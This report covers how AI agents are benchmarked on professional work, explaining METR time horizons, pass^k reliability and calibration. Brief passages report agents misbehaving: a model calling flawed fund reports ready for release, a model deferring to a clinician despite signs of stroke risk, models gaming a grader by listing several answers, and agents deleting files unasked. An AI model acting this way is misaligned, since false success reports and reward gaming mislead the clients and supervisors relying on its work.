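Agents' Last Exam reports both partial scores and full passes. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), led from the University of California, Berkeley, worked with more than 250 experts, who contributed projects that had taken them days or weeks. The benchmark has over 1,000 tasks across 55 fields of computer-based work. In one task the agent lays out a circuit board, and in another it computes legal fees from a billing register. The agent works on a virtual machine with professional software, and in most cases a script compares its output with a reference the agent can't see. Many tasks also set a condition that the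 output must meet to score at all. For example, instructions for a cutting machine score zero if they would make the tool collide with something, however good the rest of the work is.

At launch in June 2026, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness fully passed 38.1% of the easiest group of tasks, with a partial score of 64.7%. In the hardest group, it fully passed none and had a partial score of 11.2%. The main agents' average full-pass rate in that group was below 1%.

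At launch, the best agent passed 24% of the public tasks overall. By late November the best was Gemini 4 Carbon, which passed 45.9% of the 122 tasks on *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a leaderboard from Snorkel AI, which helps fund the benchmark. Its partial score was 77.4%, so it earned an average of 58% of the available credit on the tasks it failed to finish. Some of the rise since June probably comes from a change of tasks, because Claude Opus 5.5 passed 43.4% of the new set but only 38.2% of the 147 tasks on Snorkel AI's older leaderboard, *Agents' Last Exam*.

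Companies and newspapers often quote the partial score, which is higher than the share of tasks finished. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* gave the model's score as 59.3%, its partial score on the older leaderboard, though the model had finished 34.2% of the tasks.

In November, OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 above Claude Fable 5.2. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) explains that these scores also include partial credit, and that Fable's covers only 113 of the 122 tasks because a fallback model was used on the other nine. GPT-6 Astra's partial score on the newer leaderboard is 73.1%. If OpenAI used that baseline, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 78% and Fable 5.2 about 73%, which would put the new model just ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon. The lead in partial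 credit doesn't show how many tasks GPT-6.2 Astra finished.

### From missing files to missing details

As models improve, they fail in less obvious ways. On AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis found that weaker models often overlooked relevant files and handed in unusable work or nothing at all. When stronger models failed, they more often missed a requirement, sometimes one that appeared only in the source files. The firm also identified the smallest set of files an agent would have to read to meet each criterion. The strongest group of models met about 55% of the criteria that needed only the prompt but about 40% of those that needed five or more files, and weaker models' scores fell further.

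An agent can also find the right facts and fail to act on them. In a DAYJOB assignment, a clinician wants some lab results interpreted before sending a patient home on the steroid prednisone. The clinician calls the case "textbook Bell's Palsy", a facial paralysis that is usually temporary. But the patient's chart lists neck pain after moving heavy furniture and slightly slurred speech, which could point to a torn artery and a risk of stroke. GPT-5.6 Sol noted that the cause might be vascular, then reasoned "I shouldn't question the diagnosis unless necessary" and concluded that discharge was reasonable. A Grok model given the same record recommended emergency evaluation.

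Other failures start with one wrong input in otherwise consistent work. When comparing the cost of printing cheques in-house with the cost of outsourcing, Qwen 3.8 Max counted electronic payments as cheques. It counted 2,838 cheques for 2025 instead of 138 and recommended outsourcing, which costs more at the true volume. An employer may prefer the older kind of failure, such as a missing spreadsheet, because anyone can see it. To catch the wrong cheque count, a reviewer has to check the payment records.

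Sun and colleagues classified Claude Opus 4.7's failures on Agents' Last Exam and attributed about three quarters of them to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. Without specialist knowledge, the agent tended to write its own scripts instead of using professional software. That model is several releases old, so the proportions may be different for newer models.

### Is all-or-nothing marking too harsh?

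A pass/fail test can reject work over an omission that a manager would usually just ask the worker to fix. In one errand from ShellBench, a test of 100 everyday errands, the agent must pick a restaurant that every guest can reach, afford and eat at. The records include a venue closed for a private party and two branches with the same name. Koc and colleagues report that agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts but passed in only 152. In another 331 attempts, the only fault was that the agent didn't name all the files behind its decision. Without that criterion, 91% of attempts would have passed instead of 29%. The request asked for the files, so the criterion isn't arbitrary, but an agent that chose the closed venue would have received the same failing mark.

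Lowering the threshold creates a different problem, because the criteria carry equal weight. As Finley and colleagues point out, an agent working on the fund assignment could find the $25.7 million error but advise holding the reports only until someone confirms the currency unit, without insisting on a corrected price. It could then miss just one of the 20 criteria and pass at the 95% threshold, even though that criterion determines whether the client receives a false report.

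Treating decisive errors separately from minor ones would be closer to how a manager judges work. Harvey LAB-AA, a legal benchmark, partly does this by reducing the score to zero for a material factual error, such as an invented citation, but a pass still requires meeting every criterion.

A manager can also answer questions, but under DAYJOB's instructions, the agent may not ask any. A person who doubted a share price at work would phone someone, so the test is harder than office work for an agent that has noticed a problem. The rule probably made little difference in the fund and cheque assignments, where the agents gave no sign of having noticed anything to ask about.

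### The missing human scores

It is hard to judge how poor a 25% pass rate is without knowing how professionals would do. Finley and colleagues estimate how long the tasks would take people but report no human scores. The leaderboards for AA-Briefcase and Agents' Last Exam also rank AI systems only against each other.

Reviewers checked that each DAYJOB assignment can be solved from its files, and Agents' Last Exam starts from projects that experts had completed, so the work is possible. But another expert, given the same folder and no chance to ask questions, might not satisfy every item on a list of 50, and on some assignments a competent person surely would not.

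A human baseline for DAYJOB would be expensive but feasible. By Surge AI's estimates, one human attempt at each of the 130 assignments would take about 2,000 hours, roughly a working year for one person. Without this baseline, we don't know whether professionals would pass 90% of the assignments or 50%.

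## How long a task can an AI system finish on its own?

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, produces the best-known chart of AI progress. Most of the office benchmarks lack human scores, but METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. It then estimates the task length, measured by how long it takes people, at which an agent fails half the time. This is the agent's 50% time horizon.

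The hours in a time horizon are human working hours, so an agent with a 16-hour horizon doesn't necessarily run for 16 hours. GPT-5, for example, needed minutes for GDPval assignments that took experts hours.

### How METR measures it

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One task, picking out the shell script (a file of commands) from four file names, takes a person three seconds. A task of about an hour is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, with only example files to show the rules. An eight-hour task is to rewrite parts of a tool for testing trading strategies to run on graphics processors, aiming to make it 30 times faster.

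The people had about five years of relevant experience on average. They made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. METR defines a task's length as the average time of the successful attempts. The agents then try the same tasks, and a program scores their results.

For each agent, the researchers fit a logistic curve, which relates the chance of success to the logarithm of human time. The curve is S-shaped. It is close to 100% for very short tasks and close to zero for very long ones, with the steepest fall in between. If T is the length of the task, H is the agent's 50% horizon and b is the steepness of the curve, the chance of success is

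p = 1 / (1 + (T/H)ᵇ).

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

p / (1 − p) = (H/T)ᵇ.

An AI system has a 50% chance of finishing a task exactly as long as its horizon, so the odds of success are 1. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the odds are 4, because 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

### A system with a 16-hour horizon

Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 4 hours. For a 4-hour task, the formula gives odds of (16/4)ᵇ, or 4ᵇ. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so b is 1, and the odds of success are 16 divided by the task's length in hours.

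| Human time for the task | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 16 | 94% |
| 4 hours | 4 | 80% |
| 16 hours | 1 | 50% |
| 40 hours | 0.4 | 29% |
| 160 hours | 0.1 | 9% |

The longest tasks completed by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, were about 16 hours long, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a figure of about 4 hours at 80% success.

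The chance of success therefore falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no sudden drop at the horizon. This system would fail about one in 17 tasks that take a person an hour, but finish nearly three in ten that take a full working week. If its successor had twice the horizon and an equally steep curve, its odds of success would be twice as high at every task length. Its chance of success would rise from 50% to 67% on 16-hour tasks, and from 80% to 89% on 4-hour ones.

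### From 50 minutes to a working week

In March 2025, the best models had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes, meaning they could complete tasks that take a skilled person that long about half the time. Kwa and colleagues tested 13 models released since 2019 and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months, and that growth may have sped up in 2024. The 80% horizons were about five times shorter but grew at a similar rate.

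According to Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, GPT-5 reached about three hours in August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. By then METR had moved to a larger set of tasks. When METR (2026) combined the new estimates with old ones for the earliest models, it found that the doubling time since 2019 was still about seven months. Recent models were improving faster. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the new estimates, put the current pace at tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold under the seven-month trend.

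METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. The tasks in its new suite are more open-ended and much longer than those in the old one. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

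That is faster than some close observers expected. When the best model had a horizon of about five hours, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026 and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours.

A doubling every 3.6 months is about a tenfold increase a year. If that rate continued, the horizon would grow from 40 hours to a working month (167 hours) around the middle of 2027. The original extrapolation by Kwa and colleagues put this milestone between late 2028 and early 2031. However, both dates apply to the kind of task METR tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November suite also includes work that depends on judgement, where models still do worse than people.

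### Why the newest figures are the least certain

METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, or nearly four doublings, which is more than a year of progress at the current pace. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," David Rein of METR wrote, as quoted by Lee.

To find where an agent's success rate falls to 50%, researchers need tasks that it usually fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so there was little evidence of its limit. Its results would have been much the same whether its horizon was 20 hours or 60. Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be a statistical artefact. METR acknowledged in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that models had nearly exhausted the suite and that it needed longer tasks.

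Timing people on longer tasks is also difficult. One attempt at a 40-hour task takes a professional a week, and it may well fail. In the original study, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at tasks longer than the very shortest. Faisal notes that most of the human times in the November suite are estimates. The week-long horizons therefore depend heavily on judgements of how long the work would have taken people.

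Errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people affect the horizons more than the trend. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles, but the time between doublings stays the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong that allowed for uncertainty in the human times, the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 16-hour horizon could be anywhere from 7 to 37 hours.

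Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, because the tasks are harder than the successful times alone suggest. The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and the true growth in horizons would be faster than measured.

### Are the tasks too clean?

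The most common objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. A program must be able to score every result, which rules out most questions of taste or judgement. The agent never has to deal with other agents and seldom has to make a limited resource last, and its mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. Witkin cites these limitations, which METR's paper acknowledges, in *Against the METR graph*, published by the news site Transformer, and argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

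Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much this matters. They scored their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the task is novel or takes place in a changing environment. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar pace on both, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. They also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark of software problems, and found an even shorter doubling time.

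This is a reasonable reply about the trend, but it concedes part of the objection about the level. A system with a 16-hour horizon on tidy tasks probably has a shorter one on messy tasks, and Kwa and colleagues don't rule out slower progress on the work that makes up a software engineer's job. Evidence from inside OpenAI points the same way. Its agents completed only 46% of research tasks that would take people an estimated two to four hours, according to *Research acceleration* (2026).

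The focus on software is a separate limitation. Gary Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the Mythos result doesn't show that the model can do most things a person can do in 16 hours, such as watch a new two-hour film and discuss its plot sensibly. Kwa and colleagues also found evidence that time horizons can differ by a large factor between fields, so a single number for "AI" could mislead even if the software number is right.

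Marcus guessed that Mythos would complete fewer than 20% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The best score in July was in line with his guess. It had risen to 41.3% by November, but a long time horizon on software tasks has not yet meant success at most freelance work.

### Whose hours count?

METR times people who know their field but usually not the particular code. A maintainer who has worked on a program for years may know where a bug is likely to be before opening a file. To see how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues had outside contractors make a few real fixes to METR's own software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it.

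When task length was measured by the contractors' times, the agents' performance on those fixes was consistent with their measured horizons. METR's hours are therefore best read as the time a newcomer would need. If the same ratios held elsewhere, a 16-hour horizon would correspond to work that takes an experienced maintainer between about 53 minutes and 3.2 hours. The 16-hour figure is suitable for a company choosing between an agent and an outside contractor, but a figure closer to the maintainer's time is more useful for a company that wants to know whether an agent could take over from the maintainer.

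Witkin also objects that the human sample is very small and consists of METR's peers. The group is unusual, since most of them attended one of the world's top 100 universities. But a group that is uniformly faster or slower than other professionals would distort the horizons much more than the doubling time, for the reason given above.

### Is half the time good enough?

Marcus sees the 50% threshold as the main weakness. He argues that reliability has been the central problem of generative AI, and that a chart of 50% success doesn't address it. METR also publishes 80% horizons, but he points out that there are no data for 95% or 99%. In the 16-hour example, the formula gives a 95% horizon of about 50 minutes, though the formula is least trustworthy that far from the middle of the curve.

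Marcus also used the threshold to dispute a claim that Mythos had "broken" the graph. The forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that the task suite could no longer measure the limits of AI. Marcus replied that many of its tasks would still be too hard if one demanded 80% success. He is right that a suite that is too easy at one threshold can still be useful at a stricter one. But locating the 50% horizon still requires tasks that the model usually fails.

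A 50% success rate is also a stricter standard than it sounds. In the original study, people succeeded in 51% of their attempts at the longer tasks, which suggests that 50% on hard tasks is close to what a hired professional who didn't already know the code would achieve. The comparison is rough because people and agents did not attempt the same mix of tasks equally often.

A deeper objection is that METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a person needs to do it. In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Marcus and Ernest Davis found much of METR's work exemplary but called this premise flawed. One METR task, writing code that matches payments across time zones and currencies, takes experts 23 hours and 37 minutes on average, but much of that time may go on things that are slow for people and quick for a computer. Human time predicts AI success fairly well on METR's own tasks, but it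 did not on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, and a much larger study of ordinary work tasks points in the same direction as the Index.

### When length hardly matters

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested 41 language models on 6,648 tasks from O\*NET. They turned each task into one or two concrete assignments, about 12,000 in all, and had five models answer each one in writing. People with experience of the work estimated how long each assignment would take a person and rated each answer from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the answer without edits.

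Across all models, 60% of answers met that standard, and 27% were better than an average worker's. Most of the tasks take people between one and ten hours, but some take minutes and others days. Length mattered surprisingly little. Predicted success for the best models of spring 2024 fell from 67% on tasks of about six minutes to 44% on tasks of about five days.

The researchers used the same kind of logistic curve as METR. In their data, the logarithm of the odds of success falls by 0.27 when a task takes ten times as long. When they fitted METR's data in the same way, it fell by 1.08. The difference may be larger for a single model, because METR's fivefold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons implies a fall of about 2.0. The table compares the O\*NET curve with the 16-hour example.

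| | 16-hour example | O\*NET tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the odds when a task takes ten times as long | Fall by 90% | Fall by 24% |
| 50% horizon divided by 80% horizon | 4 | About 136,000 |
| Rise in success, starting from 60%, that doubles the horizon | 15 points | 2 points |

A time horizon is not a useful summary when success rates fall this slowly as tasks get longer. No particular length separates the tasks a model can do from those it can't, and a slightly different success threshold gives a very different horizon. In the O\*NET study, the best models of spring 2024 had a 60% horizon of about an hour and a half, but the 80% horizon never exceeded about five minutes, even for the best models of 2025.

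Doubling times become misleading as well. The horizon in this study doubled every 2.7 months, which looks faster than METR's 3.6. At that rate, the horizon grew nearly fiftyfold over the 15 months of data, while success on tasks of an hour and a half rose from about 60% to just over 70%. Mertens and colleagues point out that when the curve of success against task length is nearly flat, almost no improvement can produce a very short doubling time. They prefer to report the change in success rates, which was 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

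Workers would also experience the two curves differently. With METR's doubling time and the steepness of the 16-hour example, a task goes from 20% to 80% success in four doublings, or a little over 14 months. Someone whose job consists of such tasks could see AI go from mostly useless to mostly reliable in that time. At the pace of the O\*NET study, the same change takes nearly eight years, but it happens to short and long tasks at once. Mertens and colleagues call the first pattern a crashing wave and the second a rising tide.

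Mertens and colleagues tested several explanations for the difference in results. METR's suite includes tasks that take seconds, but its curve remains steep without the shortest ones. Errors in the raters' time estimates could flatten the other curve, but a typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap. Mixing weak and strong models doesn't explain the flatness either, because most models have flat curves individually.

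The researchers think a more likely reason is that METR's tasks have definite answers, while O\*NET covers a wide range of open-ended work. Subject matter alone can't explain the difference, because their computing and mathematics tasks have almost the same slope (−0.29) as the whole set. The test format may matter more, since each prompt contained all the information needed and the models had to answer in 700 words or fewer. For example, a market analysis might take a person four days, including three to collect figures. If the prompt supplies those figures, the model has only one day's work to do, but the study records a four-day task.

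The scoring method could have a similar effect. A program that scores code may reject it because of one faulty step, and longer tasks have more steps that can go wrong. A person reading a report can accept it despite a small flaw, or miss a large one.

The study also leaves out work that depends on opening files, using software or going back and forth with other people. It includes only tasks on which a language model would save at least 10% of a worker's time, by GPT-4's estimate. The 60% is therefore not a share of all work. Mertens and colleagues project that success on their tasks will reach 88–97% by 2030 if progress continues at the same pace, which they consider a fast scenario. Their measurements end with models from the third quarter of 2025, before the large gains on the Remote Labor Index.

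## How reliably does an AI system repeat its successes?

A success rate from METR or the O\*NET study is an average over many tasks, so an employer can't use it to tell whether an agent that reconciled the accounts correctly in March will do so again in April. Language models choose their words partly at random, so two runs with the same request and files can take different steps. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that even with this randomness turned off, tiny rounding differences, which depend on how busy the servers are, can change the result.

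### pass@k and pass^k

Besides pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, researchers report pass^k, the chance that all of them do. If an agent has the same chance p on every attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ.

An agent with a 70% chance of completing a task has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but only a 17% chance of succeeding in all five. A benchmark score averages these chances over all the tasks. The stricter measure, success in all k attempts, is called pass^k and comes from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark.

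Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers run each task n times, count the successes, c, and calculate what share of all possible groups of k runs contain only successes. If an agent succeeds in six of eight runs, for example, 15 of the 70 possible groups of four contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 21%. Raising the observed 75% success rate to the fourth power would give 32%, but that method overestimates pass^4 on average.

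### Random and predictable failures

Suppose two agents each succeed in 90% of their attempts. The first has a 90% chance of success on every task, so its pass^8, the chance that it solves a randomly chosen task in all eight runs, is only 43% (0.9⁸). The second always solves nine tasks out of ten and never solves the tenth, so its pass^8 is 90%.

The second agent is easier to supervise because its failures are predictable. Once the supervisor learns which kind of task it fails, a person can do those tasks and the agent can do the rest. With the first agent, any result might be wrong, so someone has to check them all.

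On 100 tasks with the average times from GDPval (109 minutes to review an attempt, 404 to do the task by hand), the first agent's supervisor would spend about 182 hours checking the work and another 67 redoing the ten failures. If the second agent's supervisor knew in advance which ten tasks it would fail, they would spend only the 67 hours needed to do those tasks by hand.

This advantage depends on recognising the bad tasks, which is harder when every assignment is a little different. The first agent is better when software can easily check the result, because retrying once after a failure raises its success rate from 90% to 99% but doesn't help the second agent.

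Real agents fall between the two. Nguyen and Fithian analyzed METR's data and found that all runs of a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases (cited in Zhao, 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*). If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%. So on METR's tasks, a good part of the failures recur when the agent repeats the task.

### Analysts, bankers and lawyers

AA-AnalystAgent has 80 questions like those a business analyst answers from spreadsheets and documents, such as reports on California's Medicaid spending. Each agent attempts every question five times, and the main score is the share of questions it gets right all five times.

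Two models can have the same average score but differ in how consistently they answer the same question correctly. When the AA-AnalystAgent test came out in August, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview were each right on about 64% of single attempts. But according to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026), Opus was right all five times on 54% of the questions, and Gemini on only 41%. Gemini got 81% right at least once, so its results were mixed on 40% of the questions, and it never solved the other 19%.

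GPT-6.2 Astra has since raised the best consistency score to 62.5%, or 50 of the 80 questions. Other models lead Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark* ranking on the more lenient measures. Inkling 2 Small is first on single attempts, at 71.3%, and Inkling 2 Mini is first on pass@5, at 91.3%. Because no model averages more than 71.3% on single attempts, at least seven eighths of GPT-6.2 Astra's correct answers come from questions that it always gets right.

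*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) tested agents eight times on each of 480 tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law. The best model at the time, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 24.0% of attempts. It solved 36.7% of the tasks at least once and 13.4% all eight times. With a 24% chance of success on every task, it would have solved 89% at least once and almost none all eight times. Most of its failures were on tasks it never solved.

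These January results are out of date. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a September revision of the test with 240 clearer tasks. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score for solving a task on all four attempts (pass^4), at 56.3%, while Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest score on single attempts, at 68.6%. The gap between the share of tasks solved at least once and the share solved every time was wider than on the original test, partly because an agent would search the emails for the client's preferences in one run but not in the next.

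Mercor, the data company behind the benchmark, now lists Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4% on single attempts. Based on that score alone, its success rate over four attempts in a row could be anywhere from 46% to 82%.

Some of the measured inconsistency probably comes from grading errors. If a grader rejected correct work 2% of the time at random, a flawless agent would pass eight runs in a row only 85% of the time. Such errors lower the score more when a longer run of successes is required. The new AI judge for APEX-Agents rejected 8.0% of the criteria that it should have passed according to human labels.

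### A constant risk per minute

A longer task gives an agent more chances to make a fatal mistake. In 2025 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord proposed a very simple model of this, in which every minute of a task, measured in human working time, carries the same risk of failure. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so an agent's 50% time horizon is its half-life. If H is the horizon and T the length of the task, the chance of success is

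p = (1/2)^(T/H).

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. As Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, explains, an agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has only a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. Solving for T gives the longest task that an agent can do at a required success rate:

T = H × ln(p) / ln(1/2).

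For an 80% success rate, the ratio of the logarithms is 0.322, so an agent with a 16-hour horizon can do tasks of up to about 5 hours. For 99%, the ratio is 0.0145 and the limit is about 14 minutes. The table compares these lengths with those from METR's logistic curve for the same 16-hour horizon.

| Required success rate | Constant risk per minute | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
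| 80% | 5.2 hours | 4 hours |
| 95% | 71 minutes | 51 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 58 seconds |

Under both models, near-certain success is possible only on tasks that take a person minutes. Their estimates differ more for very long tasks. For a task that takes a person 160 hours, the logistic curve gives the agent a 9% chance of success, while Ord's model gives it 0.1%.

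Under the constant-risk model, the 50% horizon is 69 times as long as the 99% horizon, a gap of about six doublings. At METR's old pace of seven months per doubling, agents would take roughly three and a half years to go from 50% to 99% success on tasks of a given length, or about 22 months at the recent pace of 3.6 months per doubling.

But the table's figures for success rates above 80% are extrapolations. METR's researchers warned in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a later version of their original paper, that they had too little data to measure horizons confidently at rates such as 95%.

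### Does the risk stay constant?

Ord found that his curve fit METR's data about as well as the logistic curve, better for some models and worse for others. He compared them by eye and called for a formal test. He changed his mind after other researchers fitted more flexible curves. In a February 2026 post that Zhao quotes, he wrote that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate" and that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on.

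Zhao shows that the curve can't establish this either, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half 100 hours. The average success rate falls by 25 percentage points over the first hour but by less than half a point over the eleventh, because nearly all the remaining successes are then on easy tasks. The risk of failure therefore seems to fall over time, although it is constant within every task.

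Repeated runs of the same task provide better evidence. If the risk of failure were constant over time, four runs would carry as much total risk as one run of a task four times as long, so the horizon for four successes in a row would be four times shorter than the horizon for one. In METR's data it is only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, according to an analysis by Merlet Echavarría that Zhao cites. At that ratio, a 16-hour horizon for one success would become about 7 hours for four in a row.

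At face value, this suggests that the risk of failure rises during a task, perhaps because mistakes compound. It could also mean that as tasks take people longer, their difficulty for an AI system grows faster than their length. When Zhao tested METR's newer data using only tasks that people had been timed on, he found no clear sign of a rising risk. For now, Ord's model is best used as a rule of thumb.

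### More than one kind of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University argue that a success rate leaves out most of what engineers in aviation or nuclear power mean by reliability. They propose twelve measures in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They tested 15 models, the newest of which were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, on research questions and customer-service requests. They had the agents do each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made some tools fail.

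Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives the scores, which run from 0 to 1. The table shows six of the measures.

| Measure | What a high score means | Range across the 15 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Repeated runs end the same way | 0.55–0.87 |
| Resource consistency | Repeated runs cost about the same | 0.68–0.81 |
| Fault robustness | Accuracy holds up when tools fail | 0.81–1.00 |
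| Prompt robustness | Accuracy holds up when the wording changes | 0.76–0.96 |
| Calibration | Stated confidence matches the success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| Compliance | The agent breaks no rules | 0.67–0.99 |

Most agents handled broken tools better than reworded requests, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". People who use agents at work will phrase the same request in many ways, so this weakness affects ordinary use.

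Outcome consistency for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36, and three score 0.04. An error in an early version of the paper gave every mixed result a score of zero, so figures from that version are too low. An agent also scores 1 on a task it fails every time. The least accurate agent, which succeeded in 16.7% of its attempts, has a consistency of 0.80, close to the most accurate agent's 0.85. For an employer, pass^k is more useful because it counts only repeated success.

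Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability, which seems a little too pessimistic. The most accurate agent has an overall reliability of 0.85, compared with 0.69 for the least accurate, so its shortfall from a perfect score is about half as large. Reliability still lags behind accuracy, because the most accurate agent's failure rate is about a quarter of the least accurate agent's (20% against 83%).

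They leave safety out of the overall score because an average would hide rare disasters. In the original APEX-Agents runs, for example, 36 of 30,720 attempts (about one in 850) involved agents deleting files that nobody had asked them to delete. Deletions this rare would hardly affect an average, but a single one could ruin a client's project.

### False reports of success

An agent usually ends a task with a message about what it has done. If the message presents failed work as finished, the client has little reason to look for the failure. Such a message misleads the client whether or not the model intends to deceive. In the investment fund assignment, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that nothing else prevented the release of reports that contained a $25.7 million error.

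The Princeton researchers asked each agent to rate its confidence after every task. Calibration measures whether these ratings match the agent's success rate on average. Discrimination is the chance that an agent rated a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure. Random ratings would score 0.5, and the 15 agents scored between 0.54 and 0.75.

The most accurate agent succeeded in 80.0% of its attempts but is tied for the lowest discrimination, at 0.54. Its calibration is 0.80, the same score an equally accurate agent would get by declaring itself certain after every task, so its ratings are almost no help in finding its mistakes. Another agent succeeded in 74.6% of its attempts and scores 0.93 for calibration and 0.75 for discrimination. A supervisor might well prefer this agent, because its low ratings suggest which results to check.

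Models can also score well without committing to an answer. In July 2026 Bennett and colleagues found that some models were raising their APEX-Agents scores by giving several answers where the files supported only one. This worked because the judge only checked whether the right answer was present. If a banker valued a company this way, the client would have to choose between the figures. The revised test gives no credit for such answers. The change lowered some older models' scores by more than 20%, but most of the newest models' scores did not fall.

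### Are people more reliable?

It is hard to run the same experiment on people, because someone who repeats a task remembers the first attempt. METR's data on single attempts provide a rough comparison. Ord noticed that people's success rate fell to about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half but was still above 20% at 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant risk would have left only 0.4%. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, which appears to be a slip.)

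One explanation is that people are better than the agents of early 2025 at noticing and fixing their own mistakes. Another, which Ord also mentions, is that the data combine people of different ability. The strongest people would then account for most of the successes on long tasks, just as easy tasks account for most of them in the mixture above.

The experts who graded GDPval agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so people are not very consistent judges either. An AI system therefore doesn't need a perfect pass^k to match a professional, but nobody can say what score would be enough until professionals are also tested repeatedly on the same tasks.

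### What retries and checks can recover

Retrying is cheap when software can recognise a correct result. On the analyst questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's success rate rose from 64% with one attempt to 81% with five. Five attempts cost about $4, if Artificial Analysis' cost per task of about $0.80 covers a single attempt. Smaller models can make retries cheaper still. Koc and colleagues found that GPT-6.1 Sol passed 61.4% of its attempts at ShellBench's everyday errands, nearly as many as GPT-6 Astra (62.5%), at about a sixth of the estimated cost.

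Giving the same model more attempts doesn't help with tasks it always fails, but trying a different model may. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks in unfamiliar code, compared seven models. The two top-scoring models differed by 40 points or more on 14 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher on eight of these and GPT-6 Astra on six.

Without a dependable check, a company can run the agent several times and take the most common answer. If each attempt has a 90% chance of being right, the majority of five is right 99% of the time. If the chance is 40% and the wrong answers agree with each other, the majority is right only 32% of the time, which is worse than a single attempt. Voting also works only for results that can be compared directly, such as a single figure, and not for five different slide presentations.

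A more cautious company could accept an answer only when all five runs agree and send the other questions to a person, but all five runs can make the same mistake. Artificial Analysis examined 1,567 failed attempts at the analyst questions and found that in 57% of them the agent had settled on a wrong interpretation early and stuck to it. If a document's wording makes such a misreading likely, all five runs may well make it.

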